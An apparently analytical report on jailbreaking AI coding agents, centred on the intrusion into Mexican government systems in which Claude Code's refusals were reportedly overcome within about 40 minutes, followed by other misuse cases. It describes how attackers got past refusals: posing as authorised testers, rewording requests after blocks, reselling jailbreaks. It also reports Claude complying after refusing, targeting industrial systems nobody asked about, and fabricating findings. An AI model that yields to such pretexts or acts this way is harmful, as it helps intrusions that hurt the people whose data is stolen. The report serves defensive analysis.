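# Jailbreaking AI agents: how quickly refusals can be overridden and what it means for deployment

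## Refusals, safeguards and agents

Companies that sell access to large language models, the AI systems behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude, train them to turn down certain requests, such as for help breaking into someone else's computer or building a biological weapon. A refusal is a model's learned decision not to carry out a request. A jailbreak is a way of prompting the model that gets it to comply anyway. When the model only chats, a successful jailbreak produces text, and a person still has to act on it. Many models now also run programs, edit files and browse the web for their users, so a jailbroken model can carry out the act itself. One intruder reportedly overrode the refusals of Claude Code, a programming tool made by the AI company Anthropic, in about 40 minutes. Whether that is fast, or comparable with other reported times, depends on which safeguards were in place and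 what was timed.

### From chat model to agent

A chat model takes in text and returns text. It becomes an agent when a program carries out the model's instructions and feeds the results back. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, defines an agent as software that repeatedly prompts a model, processes the output (for example, by calling a function the model has selected) and puts the result into the next prompt. A coding agent reads, writes and runs code.

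*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. In its harmless example, a user asks for an architecture diagram in the README, the file that introduces a software project to newcomers. Codex puts this request into a prompt with standing instructions, a list of available tools and a note of its working folder. The model then returns either a final message for the user or a request for a tool call. Here it first requests a command that prints the README. Codex runs the command on the user's computer, appends the file's contents to the prompt and sends the whole prompt to the model again. The model can now request a command that edits the file. The cycle ends when the model returns a plain message, in this case that the diagram is in place. When the user replies that the diagram lacks a bike shed, a new cycle begins with the entire earlier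 exchange at the top of the prompt.

A single request can set off hundreds of tool calls without further input from the user. The model runs again before each call, on a longer prompt each time, so it may refuse at the first step, at the thirtieth or never. Bolin also points out that an agent's main output is often the changes it makes on the machine. A safeguard that checked only the agent's closing message would miss most of what the agent had done.

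### The layers a request meets

A model's provider is the company that makes and serves it, and a deployer is an organisation that uses it in a product or an office. Providers combine refusals with other measures to prevent misuse, and all of these together are called safeguards, or guardrails. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) calls this approach "defense in depth", meaning that no single mechanism is perfect but together they make misuse much harder.

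Account and access rules apply before the user types anything, so they rely on what the provider knows about the user, not on the request. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for a model that the company released in September, describes a programme in which security professionals verify their identity to get wider help. It also describes a stricter setting for accounts that OpenAI rates as higher risk, under which the model refuses a broader range of security work. Because these rules apply to accounts, someone who takes over a trusted account could get the wider help, and OpenAI lists compromised trusted identities among the threats it plans for.

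The next safeguard is the input classifier. A classifier is a separate, usually smaller, AI system that checks requests or outputs and can block them. An input classifier receives the text of the request and often the conversation so far. OpenAI runs a quick classifier over every conversation to check only whether the topic is cybersecurity or dangerous biology and chemistry. If it is, a slower model checks whether the content falls into a forbidden category and blocks it if it does. Both models check answers as well as requests.

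The model itself may still refuse a request that gets through. It works from the full prompt, which in an agent includes the results of every tool call so far and may reveal much more than the opening message. But it cannot verify who is sending the request. Training also instills only a tendency to refuse, so refusal is not guaranteed. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests on a set of cybersecurity jailbreak tests, against 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Such tests use deliberately hostile prompts, and the failure rate on everyday traffic would be quite different.

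Output classifiers inspect what the model produces, so they can catch a harmful answer even when the question sounded innocent. OpenAI has added a type that monitors the numerical activity inside the model while it generates text. When the pattern resembles activity that precedes harmful content, the system pauses output to the user, and a second check either blocks it or lets it continue. A check on a single conversation cannot catch harm spread over several. OpenAI warns that a user can combine individually permissible steps across sessions, accounts and products into a harmful whole.

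Usage review comes after the other safeguards and can draw on the most information, because it can cover an account's whole history. According to Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude*, the company's safeguards team enforces policy in real time and also looks for new kinds of misuse. OpenAI can send accounts that cross a risk threshold to deeper automated review and sometimes to a person, who may restrict, suspend or ban them. When a business builds its own product on the model, all its customers arrive through one account, which makes individual users hard to tell apart. OpenAI therefore lets such businesses attach an identifier for each end user. Later review cannot undo a theft that took an afternoon, but it can prevent the next one.

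How much protection the layers give together depends on whether they miss the same attacks. If two layers each miss one attack in ten, one in a hundred gets past both when their failures are independent, but one in ten does when they miss the same attacks. NIST cautions that detection systems may have failures that correlate with those of the models they monitor. For this reason, OpenAI trains Astra's biology refusals separately from its classifiers.

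"Jailbroken" can also mean different things. The refusal scores OpenAI published in the jailbreak section of the Astra card come from the bare model, without the classifiers that surround it in production, so someone who jailbreaks the bare model has defeated only one layer of protection.

### Jailbreaks and prompt injection

People often say "prompt injection" when they mean jailbreaking, as the software developer Willison (2024) complained. The two differ in who the attacker is. In a jailbreak, the user works against the provider's rules, and the person harmed is usually somebody outside the conversation. In a prompt injection, a third party hides instructions in material that the agent will read, and the user is often the victim.

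In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter who uses a model to score job applications. A candidate can attack the model without access to the recruiter's system by putting invisible text in a CV that tells the model to approve it. David C explains that a language model has no internal boundary between instructions and data. It predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from all the text so far, whatever its source. He doubts that anyone will ever fully fix this vulnerability. On this view, designers should assume that anyone who can get text to an agent may be able to use its tools.

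The terms "jailbreak" and "prompt injection" are not yet used consistently. NIST and OpenAI also describe "direct" prompt injection, in which the user tries to override the application developer's instructions, and NIST treats a jailbreak as a direct attack aimed at the restrictions on a model's output. One attack can also combine the two, since a hidden instruction in a web page can contain a jailbreak.

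Which defences work for an agent depends on who is attacking it. Many coding agents can ask the user for approval before they run a command. This helps against prompt injection, because a user who sees an unexpected command has good reason to stop it. It does nothing against a jailbreak, because the user giving approval is the attacker.

### Dual use

Many requests in security work are dual use, meaning that they can serve legitimate or harmful ends. For example, a tester hired by a server's owner and an intruder would both ask a coding agent, in much the same words, to check whether the server's login page lets people in without a password.

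Anthropic classes penetration testing (authorised attempts to break in) as "high-risk dual use" in its description of the safeguards on its model Claude Fable 5. It writes that legitimate and harmful cases differ in "who is doing the work, and under what authorization". The model can't verify either from the text of a request, which is all it has to go by, because an intruder can also claim to have a contract.

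Anthropic means to block ransomware for everyone, and to let everyone fix known flaws or analyse logs. For requests in between, a provider has to choose whether it would rather block some legitimate users or help some attackers. For Fable 5, Anthropic chose to block the high-risk group of requests until it has better ways of restricting access to people it knows to be legitimate, which shuts out a great many professionals. It also set its classifiers to block a band of requests that are probably harmless, which it calls the safety margin. This produces more false positives, harmless requests that a safeguard blocks, but lets fewer harmful ones through. OpenAI addresses the same problem with identity checks, which let it judge whether a user is legitimate from the account, where there is some evidence about the person, rather than from the conversation.

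### Narrow and universal jailbreaks

Classifiers block some requests that aren't dangerous as a safety margin, so getting past them does not always help an attacker much. Anthropic calls a jailbreak minor if it only unblocks requests within that margin or slightly beyond it. A narrow harmful jailbreak unblocks one specific dangerous behaviour. A universal jailbreak unblocks a whole class of dangerous behaviours with a single technique. OpenAI describes it as a jailbreak that works across many prohibited requests without a redesign for each.

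A jailbreak's breadth matters because serious harm tends to take many steps. An intruder has to get into a network, move around in it and take something out, and if a jailbreak covers only one of these tasks, the intruder has to do the others by other means. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic expects to eliminate universal jailbreaks. OpenAI thinks some probably exist for any model of this type and tries to ensure that finding them takes a lot of time and resources, while Anthropic thinks a fully robust model is probably impossible.

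Capability gain, also called uplift, is what a jailbreak gives an attacker beyond the tools already available. Anthropic illustrates it with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software. If a jailbreak had led a model to find Log4Shell in December 2021, before any other tool could, that would have been a severe failure. The same output today would rate zero for capability gain, because every scanner detects the flaw.

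### Four meanings of "time to jailbreak"

Published times to jailbreak range from minutes to days, partly because they measure different intervals.

| Measure | The clock starts when | The clock stops when |
|---|---|---|
| Session time | an attacker begins a session with the model | the model first carries out a request it should have refused |
| Development time | expert testers begin work on a model's safeguards | they have a technique that works; the unit is hours of labour |
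| Launch-to-claim time | the provider releases the model | somebody publicly claims a jailbreak |
| Reuse time | a person who already has a technique starts to apply it | the technique works for that person |

The 40 minutes in the Claude Code case covers only the session and excludes any time the attacker spent learning or preparing beforehand. It also comes from a biased sample, because news reports seldom cover intruders who give up.

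Most figures for how long jailbreaks take to develop come from professional testers. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* reports that the institute's own team needed minutes to find a universal jailbreak in one generation of models and several hours in the next, roughly a 40-fold increase. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk by a researcher at the institute, Davies (2025) reports a rise from 10 minutes to 7 hours over six months (a factor of 42), which may well be the same comparison. Most would-be attackers are less skilled than these testers, but testers sometimes get help that an outsider would not. For example, OpenAI told its external testers at which stage a safeguard had blocked them, and its internal team could often read the model's reasoning.

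The time between a model's launch and a claimed jailbreak is calendar time, and any number of people may be trying at once, so it can be short for a famous model even if each of them would need weeks alone. Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9, 2026. SecurityWeek reported that a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed shortly afterwards to have bypassed its restrictions. An Anthropic spokesperson told SecurityWeek that the post did not demonstrate a jailbreak of the model's safety systems, so even the end point of this interval is open to dispute. Separately, researchers at Amazon had found a way past some of the safeguards, and the US government knew of their report by June 12.

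Reusing a known jailbreak can take far less time than any of these. Anthropic's draft severity scale for jailbreaks scores how easily someone can obtain a technique separately from how much effort it takes to turn it into a working attack. A technique that took experts seven hours to develop might take the reader of a public post one minute to use, if it works on the first try. The technique works only until the provider blocks it, but a later model may let it through again. OpenAI reran known jailbreaks against Astra to check for this and found no material regressions. Its searches for new techniques did find more jailbreaks, and it added mitigations for them.

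## The 40-minute case: the intrusion into Mexican government systems

The 40-minute figure comes from a blog post by Gambit Security, an Israeli start-up, titled *Prevention has lost its edge. Resilience is the winning play* (2026). On February 24, 2026, the company announced that intruders had used AI to break into at least nine Mexican government bodies and copy hundreds of millions of records. According to the post's only sentence on the refusals, the AI at first refused to carry out the requests in full, but the attackers got past its guardrails "within approximately 40 minutes" by posing as an authorised penetration tester. Gambit did not define the interval more precisely, and promised a technical report.

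### What the clock measured

The technical report followed on April 10. Three days later, the threat-intelligence company SOCRadar published a summary, *Claude Code & ChatGPT Used to Steal Millions of Records* (2026). According to the summary, the interval runs from Claude Code's initial refusal to "live remote code execution on a government server", meaning that the attacker could run commands from elsewhere on a machine belonging to the SAT, Mexico's federal tax authority.

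That end point came some time after Claude stopped refusing. Claude still had to help find a weakness in the server, write code to exploit it and correct the code until it worked. SOCRadar reproduces one of Gambit's logs from this work, in which Claude made eight script edits in seven minutes.

Zoe Miranda, a data analyst at the Thomson Reuters Institute, read Gambit's report for an article on North American trade, *USMCA in the age of AI*. Miranda (2026) writes that the attacker got around Claude's objections only three minutes after the prompts that triggered them, and breached the tax portal in under an hour. If Miranda and SOCRadar are both right, overcoming the refusal took a few of the 40 minutes and ordinary hacking took the rest.

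Popular coverage missed this distinction. Live Science's *Hackers used AI to steal hundreds of millions of Mexican government* says the hackers needed only 40 minutes to jailbreak Claude's guardrails, which is also the natural reading of the February post. The refusal probably held for less time than that. The 40 minutes better describes how soon after the first refusal the attacker was inside a government server, which is what a defender would want to know anyway. It is not quite a session time as defined earlier, because it leaves out the part of the session before that refusal and includes time after the model had complied.

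The 40 minutes do not include the attacker's preparation, which SOCRadar dates to November 2025. The attacker set up a project then and wrote prompts in advance, though SOCRadar does not say how many hours that took. Hackread's *Hacker Used Claude Code, GPT-4.1 to Exfiltrate Hundreds of Millions of Mexican* dates the first session with Claude to December 27. Oasis Security's *Uncovering Claude-Assisted Attacks on Mexico* (2026), based on files from a server that the attacker controlled, gives the same date for the start of the intrusion and also reports an initial refusal. The preparation therefore began at least several weeks before the 40 minutes.

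### The campaign

From late December 2025 to mid-February 2026, the attacker sent Claude Code 1,088 prompts over 34 sessions, and Claude ran 5,317 commands in response, or about 4.9 per prompt. Claude generated and ran about 75% of the commands executed remotely on the victims' systems.

A ratio of five to one is low for a coding agent and suggests that a person was steering it closely. Gambit, quoted by Miranda, calls the campaign "a hybrid, human-directed operation". The refusals achieved little overall, since Claude could have declined before any of those 5,317 commands and went ahead each time.

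The attacker also used a second model, OpenAI's GPT-4.1. A program of 17,550 lines collected technical data from 305 of the tax authority's servers and sent it to GPT-4.1 through OpenAI's API. GPT-4.1 returned 2,597 structured reports on how the servers were set up and where the attacker could go next. According to Live Science, the attacker then gave these reports to Claude. The industrial-security company Dragos examined the attacker's files and found that Claude had also written the program.

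The attacker left behind more than 400 scripts, including 20 written to exploit 20 different publicly catalogued flaws. Besides copying data from the tax authority, the attacker built a service that looked up taxpayers in its live systems and used it to produce forged tax certificates with real details. Miranda notes that the attacker could not forge the digital seal, so anyone who checked it would have caught the forgery.

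For *Hacker Used Anthropic’s Claude to Steal Mexican Data Trove* (2026), Bloomberg asked most of the organizations named in Gambit's findings to comment. The table shows their responses alongside the losses Gambit reports, as SOCRadar lists them.

| Organisation | Loss according to Gambit | Response to Bloomberg |
|---|---|---|
| SAT (federal tax authority) | 195 million taxpayer records, 52 million directory records | Reviewed its access logs and found no evidence of a breach |
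| Mexico City civil registry | About 220 million civil records | None |
| State of Mexico | 15.5 million vehicle records, 3.6 million property-owner records | None |
| Jalisco state | 50,000 patient records, 17,000 records of domestic violence victims, control of its server infrastructure | Denied a breach; said only federal networks were affected |
| National Electoral Institute | 13,800 voter-card records | Had identified no breach or unauthorised access in recent months |
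| Michoacán state | 2.28 million property records, 2,000 user accounts with readable passwords | None |
| Monterrey water utility | 3,500 procurement records, 5,000 vendor bids | Detected no intrusion in the second half of 2025 |
| Tamaulipas state | Compromise of the system that manages staff accounts | None |
| Mexico City health department | Break-in to an email server | Not among the bodies in Bloomberg's story |

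Gambit's totals are best taken as orders of magnitude, because Gambit was still revising them between February and April. Its February post lists "295 civil records", a figure that Live Science repeats. This looks like a slip for 295 million, but the April figure is about 220 million. The 195 million taxpayer records cannot represent 195 million living taxpayers, since Mexico has roughly 130 million inhabitants. Companies, dead people and duplicates presumably make up part of that total.

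### What Claude refused

Gambit gave Bloomberg a transcript of part of the early exchange. The attacker wanted Claude to test the tax authority's systems and set rules that included deleting logs and command history. Claude called these red flags. "In legitimate bug bounty, you don't need to hide your actions", it wrote, adding that legitimate testers need to document what they do. (A bug bounty is a reward that an organisation offers to outsiders who report flaws in its systems.) According to Miranda, Claude also asked the attacker for verification.

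Claude correctly recognized a hint that the user had no permission, which most dual-use requests don't contain, but minutes later it was helping anyway. Better recognition of harmful requests, which is much of what refusal training aims for, would therefore not have been enough in this case. A refusal turns down one request but leaves the conversation open and the account active, unless another safeguard acts on the suspicion the model expressed.

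Claude kept refusing some requests after the first session. An Anthropic representative told Bloomberg that the hacker had probed Claude continuously until a jailbreak worked, and that Claude still refused some demands during the campaign. Live Science quotes Eyal Sela, Gambit's director of threat intelligence, as saying that throughout the campaign Claude questioned whether operations were legitimate, asked for evidence of authorisation and declined to write certain tools.

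How much the refusals hindered the attacker is less clear. According to Hackread, the attacker simply tried again. Portnox, which sells network access control, read the same report as showing that the attacker spent significant effort on workarounds and gave up some approaches entirely. It calls this friction "real and meaningful". The two accounts could both be true of different requests, but neither includes the number of refusals or the time lost to them. Estimating how much refusals delay an attacker would require those figures, because the 40 minutes alone cannot show it.

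After the first success, the attacker still had to deal with refusals on and off for weeks, so the term "jailbroken" is misleading if it suggests a lasting change in the model.

### Where the accounts conflict

Sources disagree on the number of attackers. Gambit's February post refers to "a small group of individuals", and Live Science also describes a group. SOCRadar, Hackread and Portnox, all working from the April report, describe one operator, as does Oasis, which examined the attacker's server itself. The later account is probably more accurate because it is based on closer analysis. However, the files on the server record prompts and commands, which would look much the same if two people had taken turns at one keyboard. The number matters because much of the alarm about the case rests on the claim that AI let one person do the work of a team.

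Reports of the campaign's length range from one month to two and a half. The shorter figure appears in Bloomberg's story and in *Incident 1430* (2026), an entry in the public AI Incident Database that dates the campaign from December 2025 to January 2026. It may come from a misreading of Gambit's statement that nine institutions were affected within a month of the first intrusion, which describes how fast the attacker spread but not how long the attacker stayed. Live Science reports two and a half months, but the dates it gives, December 27 to the middle of February, span only about seven weeks. The longer figure would fit if the count started at the beginning of December.

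A less important discrepancy is the number of victims. Bloomberg names eight bodies, and SOCRadar lists nine by adding the Mexico City health department. Security Affairs' *Claude code abused to steal 150GB in cyberattack on Mexican agencies* reports ten agencies and a financial institution. In February, Gambit gave the number as "at least" eight organisations besides the tax authority.

OpenAI's statement is harder to reconcile with Gambit's findings. The company told Bloomberg that it had identified attempts by the hacker to use its models in breach of its policies, that its tools had refused to comply and that it had banned the accounts. But Gambit recovered 2,597 reports that GPT-4.1 had written about the tax authority's servers. Gambit says the attacker also asked ChatGPT how to move through networks and how likely detection was. Both accounts could be accurate if OpenAI was referring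 only to the attempts it had noticed. A request to summarise a server's configuration looks like routine administration, so a model has little reason to refuse it. In that case, the refusals covered only the part of the work that looked like hacking, and readers learn little from the statement about the rest. OpenAI made the statement in February, before Gambit published its count of the reports.

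The tax authority's denial came a little later than the others and is missing from the early version of Bloomberg's story that appeared as Claims Journal's *Hacker Used Anthropic’s Claude to Steal Sensitive Mexican Data* (2026). It rests on access logs, but the attacker had told Claude to delete logs, so clean logs are weaker evidence than they would normally be. The water utility's answer covers only the second half of 2025, and Dragos dates the break-in there to January 2026, so the two statements don't contradict each other. Jalisco denied a breach of its own systems but conceded that somebody had got into federal networks. The electoral institute's denial is the most direct, and no public evidence settles whether it is correct. Bloomberg also reports that Mexican officials said in December that they were investigating breaches at several public institutions, though there is no clear link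 to this case.

Gambit had reasons to play up the story. It published the findings as it announced its public launch and $61 million in funding. In its February post, which is also a sales argument, Gambit claims that prevention no longer works, that companies should invest in the ability to recover, and that "No amount of prevention investment would have made this attack impossible." The other companies that wrote about the case also saw in it a need for what they sell: Dragos for industrial network monitoring, Portnox for access control, and SOCRadar for threat intelligence.

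However, evidence beyond Gambit's word supports the core of the account. Gambit found its evidence in publicly accessible files, including long conversations with Claude. Oasis also examined files from one of the attacker's servers, though these may overlap with Gambit's. The best corroboration comes from Anthropic, which has its own records and little to gain from admitting a jailbreak. It investigated, confirmed that the hacker had bypassed Claude's guardrails, and banned the accounts. Anthropic's statement to Bloomberg does not mention the 40 minutes, so Gambit remains the only source for the timing.

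### Known techniques and ordinary weaknesses

Gambit asked Dragos to analyse the intrusion at the Monterrey water utility. Dragos' *AI in the Breach* draws on more than 350 files, mostly AI-generated malicious scripts, and is the most useful account of what Claude added to the attacker's abilities.

After the attacker entered the utility's office network in January 2026, Claude surveyed the network and found a server that links office systems to operational technology, the computers that monitor and control physical equipment such as pumps. Nobody had asked Claude to look for such a server, and the attacker had shown no prior interest in industrial systems and no real knowledge of them. Claude recognised what the server was, rated it a valuable target and read the manufacturer's documentation. It then ran a large automated password-guessing attack, which failed. Dragos saw no further evidence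 that the attacker had reached the control systems.

Dragos says many of the techniques are well documented in public sources, and it saw no new capability against industrial systems. Its analysts were impressed by how fast Claude worked. Claude wrote tools, tested them and revised them according to what had worked, doing in hours what would traditionally take days or weeks. The methods were old, so the capability gain lay in speed and in filling gaps in the attacker's knowledge.

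The size of the gain depends on how skilled the attacker already was, and the accounts disagree on that too. Portnox describes a skilled attacker whom AI made faster. Miranda credits the attacker with "intermediate knowledge of cybersecurity" and quotes a prompt so vague that a working programmer is unlikely to have written it. SOCRadar notes that the attacker sometimes asked Claude to explain unfamiliar systems. Someone who needs such explanations gets more out of an agent than an expert does, so the gain may have been considerable even though every technique was public.

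The victims' defences were often poor. Hackread, following Gambit's report, mentions outdated software, unchanged passwords and networks without internal divisions. According to Portnox, the report concludes that standard security controls could have addressed all the underlying vulnerabilities. This is hard to reconcile with the February post's claim about prevention. Even if no spending could have made the attack impossible, routine maintenance may have made it much harder, and the water utility offers some support for that. Dragos calls the compromise of the utility's office network significant, but the attacker took only a few thousand procurement records and bids there, compared with millions of records elsewhere. SOCRadar attributes the difference to better patching, maintenance and password handling.

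The 40-minute figure reflects the state of the tax authority's systems as well as Claude's safeguards. Most of that time was spent breaking into one server. An attacker using the same jailbreak would have needed longer to break into a well-maintained server, or would have failed.

### How far one case goes

A single observation is weak evidence of how long attackers typically need. Suppose their times follow an exponential distribution, the usual model for a wait in which success is equally likely at every moment. One observed time of 40 minutes then gives a 95% confidence interval for the average of about 11 minutes to 26 hours. (The limits are 40 minutes divided by 3.69 and by 0.0253, the values that cut off the top and bottom 2.5% of an exponential distribution with mean one.) Even under this convenient assumption, the case is consistent with a safeguard that lasts 15 minutes on average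 or one that lasts a day.

Even that interval is valid only if the attacker was picked at random, and successful attackers are more likely to make the news. If 49 other people had tried the same thing that week and given up after an evening of refusals, the public record would look the same. Anthropic (2026) wrote in its September threat report that sophisticated and persistent actors continuously test its safeguards, which suggests that many attempts never reach the news. Attackers who succeeded and removed the evidence are also missing from the public record, and they may have been faster.

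The figure also comes from only one generation of models. Anthropic told Bloomberg in February that it feeds examples of malicious activity back into Claude, and that Claude Opus 4.6, then among its newest models, included probes that can disrupt misuse. The first session, in December, predates that model, and Anthropic has released several stronger ones since. Their safeguards may hold for longer, but a more capable agent would also need less time for the hacking that filled most of the 40 minutes. The total time on a current model could therefore be longer or shorter. Timed tests in which experts attack successive models under known conditions are a better guide to the trend.

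The case shows that a commercial coding agent's trained refusal, though correct and well explained, delayed a real attacker by less than an hour. The attacker seems to have had no inside knowledge of the model and, by most accounts, worked alone. Anyone who relies on refusals alone to keep an agent from assisting an intrusion has to allow for that possibility, however rare it turns out to be.

The seven weeks that followed matter at least as much. Claude voiced its suspicion in the first session, but the attacker was still sending prompts in February. According to Bloomberg, Anthropic investigated Gambit's claims, disrupted the activity and banned the accounts, which suggests that someone outside the company raised the alarm. If Anthropic had closed the account on the first day, the attacker might still have had the one server, but the other eight organisations would have gained time.

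The bans may not have ended the activity. Unit 42, the threat-research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, links Gambit's case to a cluster of intrusions in Mexico and Ecuador that was still active in April and June 2026. One of the servers it lists for the cluster is the machine Oasis had examined. In April the attackers struggled to extract data and worked through one numbered script after another, which Unit 42 reads as a sign of AI help. They also ran their own chat interface, a type that lets users switch between models from different companies. Unit 42 concludes that they were still relying on commercial models, two months after Anthropic and OpenAI said they had banned the accounts.

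## Other recorded misuse of coding agents

The intruder in Mexico got past Claude's refusals by posing as an authorised tester. Months earlier, a Chinese state-sponsored group had used much the same pretext on Claude Code, according to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). *Captured Logs Reveal Hackers Using Claude and Codex to Breach Companies*, by the malware research group OALABS, describes an amateur who broke into at least 14 companies and used the pretext on both Claude Code and Codex. *How One Threat Actor Turned Frontier AI Into an Offensive Platform* (Maor, 2026) describes a seller called Trim who built a hacking service on jailbroken Claude models. Anthropic's September threat report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), describes a lone hacktivist (a politically motivated hacker) who ran Claude on stolen access keys.

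| | Espionage group | Amateur | Trim | Hacktivist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who reported it, from what records | Anthropic, from Claude usage | OALABS, from session logs on a hacked server | Cato Networks, from forum posts | Anthropic, from Claude usage |
| Refusals | Claude needed convincing; no count published | Ten policy blocks in over 1,000 sessions | An obstacle that Trim taught others to get past | None described |
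| Pretext | Defensive testing by a security firm | Authorised testing or research | Several, posted on a forum | None described |
| Work done by AI | 80–90% of tactical work | Almost all the hacking went through Claude | One component beside 14 ordinary scanning tools | Used at every stage; no share given |
| What stopped it | Anthropic noticed the sustained activity and banned accounts | The server's owner found the intruder | Nothing reported by July 2026 | Anthropic disrupted it |

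### The espionage campaign and its critics

Anthropic detected the campaign in mid-September 2025. The attackers targeted roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and Anthropic confirmed "a handful" of successful intrusions. The attackers told Claude that they worked for legitimate security firms and were testing defences. Anthropic does not say how long they took to get Claude to comply, so the case cannot be compared with the 40-minute figure.

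The claim that AI did 80 to 90% of the work is hard to interpret because Anthropic does not define the unit of work. It inferred the share from the volume and pace of requests, which peaked at several operations per second. In one of its two worked examples, Claude works for one to four hours and a person for two to ten minutes; in the other, Claude works for two to six hours and a person for five to twenty minutes. Measured by time, the human share is about 3 to 5%. But people still controlled the operation, because they used those minutes to decide whether to move from reconnaissance to breaking in, and what to steal.

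Claude's refusals did not end the campaign. Anthropic says the attackers' sustained activity eventually triggered detection, and it banned accounts over the next ten days as it identified them. It does not say how long the attackers had been active before they were detected.

*Anthropic Cyberattack Report Sparks Controversy*, a news item from the teaching company DeepLearning.AI, collects objections from several outside researchers who were unconvinced by the report. They pointed out that only a few of the dozens of attacks had succeeded, and that the attackers relied on common open-source tools that defenders already knew how to counter. Some said agents could not yet carry out multi-step tasks without human input. "The threat actors aren't inventing something new here," the researcher Kevin Beaumont wrote. Anthropic also did not name the victims or explain how it detected the attacks or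 linked them to China. China's foreign ministry said the country does not support hacking.

Anthropic itself said that Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes made them up, for example by reporting passwords that did not work. The attackers had to check everything Claude told them, which used up some of the time it saved.

Evidence from 2026 refutes the doubt about what agents can do. The logs from Mexico and from the 14-company case show agents carrying out long intrusions, and in both cases people outside Anthropic recovered the records. Beaumont's point about novelty has held up better. Anthropic wrote in September 2026 that none of the operations in its new report depended on an entirely novel technique, and that the cost of labour had changed. That change also weakens the objection about the low success rate, because if an attempt takes a few minutes of a person's time, attacks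 can still be worthwhile when most of them fail. The complaint about missing detail still stands, since nobody outside the company can check the figures of 30 targets and 80 to 90%.

### Fourteen companies and ten blocks

OALABS got its evidence because the attacker carelessly put Claude Code and Codex on a server that belonged to a friend of the researchers. The friend copied the whole working folder before cleaning the machine. Its logs contained the attacker's prompts, the tools the agents used, the models' reasoning and any policy violations. *AI Let An Amateur Hacker Breach 14 Companies With Incredibly Simple Prompts* (Ahmed, 2026), published in August, retells OALABS's June findings rather than reporting a second case.

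Across more than 1,000 sessions, Claude Opus 4.5 produced nine policy violations and GPT-5.2-Codex produced one, or fewer than one block per hundred sessions. The count may leave out times when a model expressed reluctance without blocking the request. The attacker presented the work as an authorised exercise and usually got past a block by rewording the request. Rewording presumably takes minutes at most, but this is a guess from the description.

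Help Net Security's *Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies* (2026) reports that most of the blocks came when the attacker asked how to make money from stolen data. Both models often recognised that a legitimate tester would have no reason to sell it. The attacker still eventually got a list of options, and Claude ranked the victims by estimated value in a report titled "Goldmine". The logs do not show whether any of this earned money. The data had already left the companies by the time the models objected, so a firm refusal then would have prevented only the extortion or sale.

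The same safeguards also got in the way of the investigators at OALABS, who ran into several policy violations while using Claude to build a tool for reading the logs. OALABS's editor, a professional reverse engineer (someone who takes software apart to see how it works), argues against changes that would wrongly flag more security work, and doubts that even people can reliably tell an authorised test from a crime. The editor adds that the models in this case were at least a generation old and that attackers could probably get the same results from less restrictive ones. Stricter refusals might then hinder defenders more than attackers. This argument is weaker if the less restrictive models are also much less capable, and the logs are not enough to tell whether they are.

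The attacker seems to have depended heavily on the agents. According to Help Net Security, many prompts were vague orders, and Claude worked out which services to examine, wrote the code to exploit them and collected the data. The logs of the break-ins also include a request from the attacker for Claude to edit a CV containing a full name and location.

The copy of Claude Code belonged to a software developer who had used it for months on website design and similar projects. Someone broke into the developer's machine on February 2, 2026, and two weeks later copied the whole installation to another server. For a time, the developer and the attacker were using the same Claude installation. Checks on the account holder would have found a real customer with a harmless history, so only a change in behaviour could have revealed the attacker. Help Net Security mentions no intervention by Anthropic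 or OpenAI.

### Trim and the resale of jailbreaks

In March 2026, a user of a Russian-language crime forum called Trim posted a free tutorial on getting past Claude's safeguards. Maor, who works for the network security company Cato Networks, dates the post to March 13, while Mascellino (2026), in *Russian Hacker Turns Jailbroken Claude Into Pentest Platform*, dates it to March 31. On June 21, 82 to 100 days after the tutorial, Trim returned with a finished product, an automated service that scans websites for weaknesses and uses Claude Opus 4.8 as one of its models.

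There is less evidence that anyone has paid for the service. Trim offered free keys to the first 50 testers and was still looking for partners to help make money from it. Neither account identifies a paying customer. The claim that the service can assess a website and produce a report in under ten minutes comes from Trim's own advertising. It is also unclear how much a buyer would gain from the jailbreak, because the product includes 14 conventional scanning tools, some of which would find weaknesses without any AI.

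Even so, resale reduces the protection that a long search for a jailbreak provides, because buyers do not have to repeat the search. Suppose a seller needs seven hours to find a technique, the longer of the times Davies reported, and 50 people then use it. The search averages 8.4 minutes per user. If better safeguards make it ten times as long, the average rises to 84 minutes, but the seller still does all the searching, and customers who arrive afterward wait no longer than before. With a hosted service, the customer may never see a refusal, because the seller's software interacts with the model.

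Resale also gives the provider an advantage, since blocking one technique can cut off every customer at once. If a technique works for L days before the provider blocks it, and the seller then needs S days to find another, the service works L / (L + S) of the time. A technique that lasts a week and takes seven hours to replace keeps the service running 96% of the time. If the replacement takes a week, the share falls to 50%, and if the provider also blocks each technique within a day, it falls to 12.5%. The provider therefore disrupts the service most by both blocking techniques quickly and making new ones slow to find. These figures somewhat overstate the provider's advantage, because a seller can also switch to another company's model, and Trim's March post already recommended some for requests that Claude would not carry out.

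Attackers can buy access to models as well as jailbreaks. Anthropic describes a market in which criminals collect keys that customers have accidentally exposed in apps and public code, and sell them through brokers. The hacktivist found keys in a similar way and used them to run a campaign for a month, mixing its traffic with that of the keys' owners. But buyers also get cheated, and they have little recourse when they do, so buying doesn't always save an attacker the work of searching. One Russian- and Ukrainian-speaking group sold cheap "Claude" access that secretly led to a different model, and also stole its customers' Anthropic credentials.

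### Attempts that models refused or targets withstood

Providers can see failed attempts that never reach the news, though they publish few of them. The hacktivist in Anthropic's September report got inside at least 14 of 42 targets, so as many as 28 may have escaped a breach. Another attacker targeted roughly 30 AI companies in about four days, trying to reach an unreleased Claude model. Every route failed, but the attacker stole keys from at least one AI vendor along the way. Anthropic does not attribute the failures in either case to a refusal.

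The clearest refusal in that report came when the operator of a Russian propaganda campaign in the Central African Republic asked Claude to name real people as militants, so that security forces would act against them. Claude refused, and the operator used claims from anonymous sources instead. The refusal may have protected those people, but the campaign continued.

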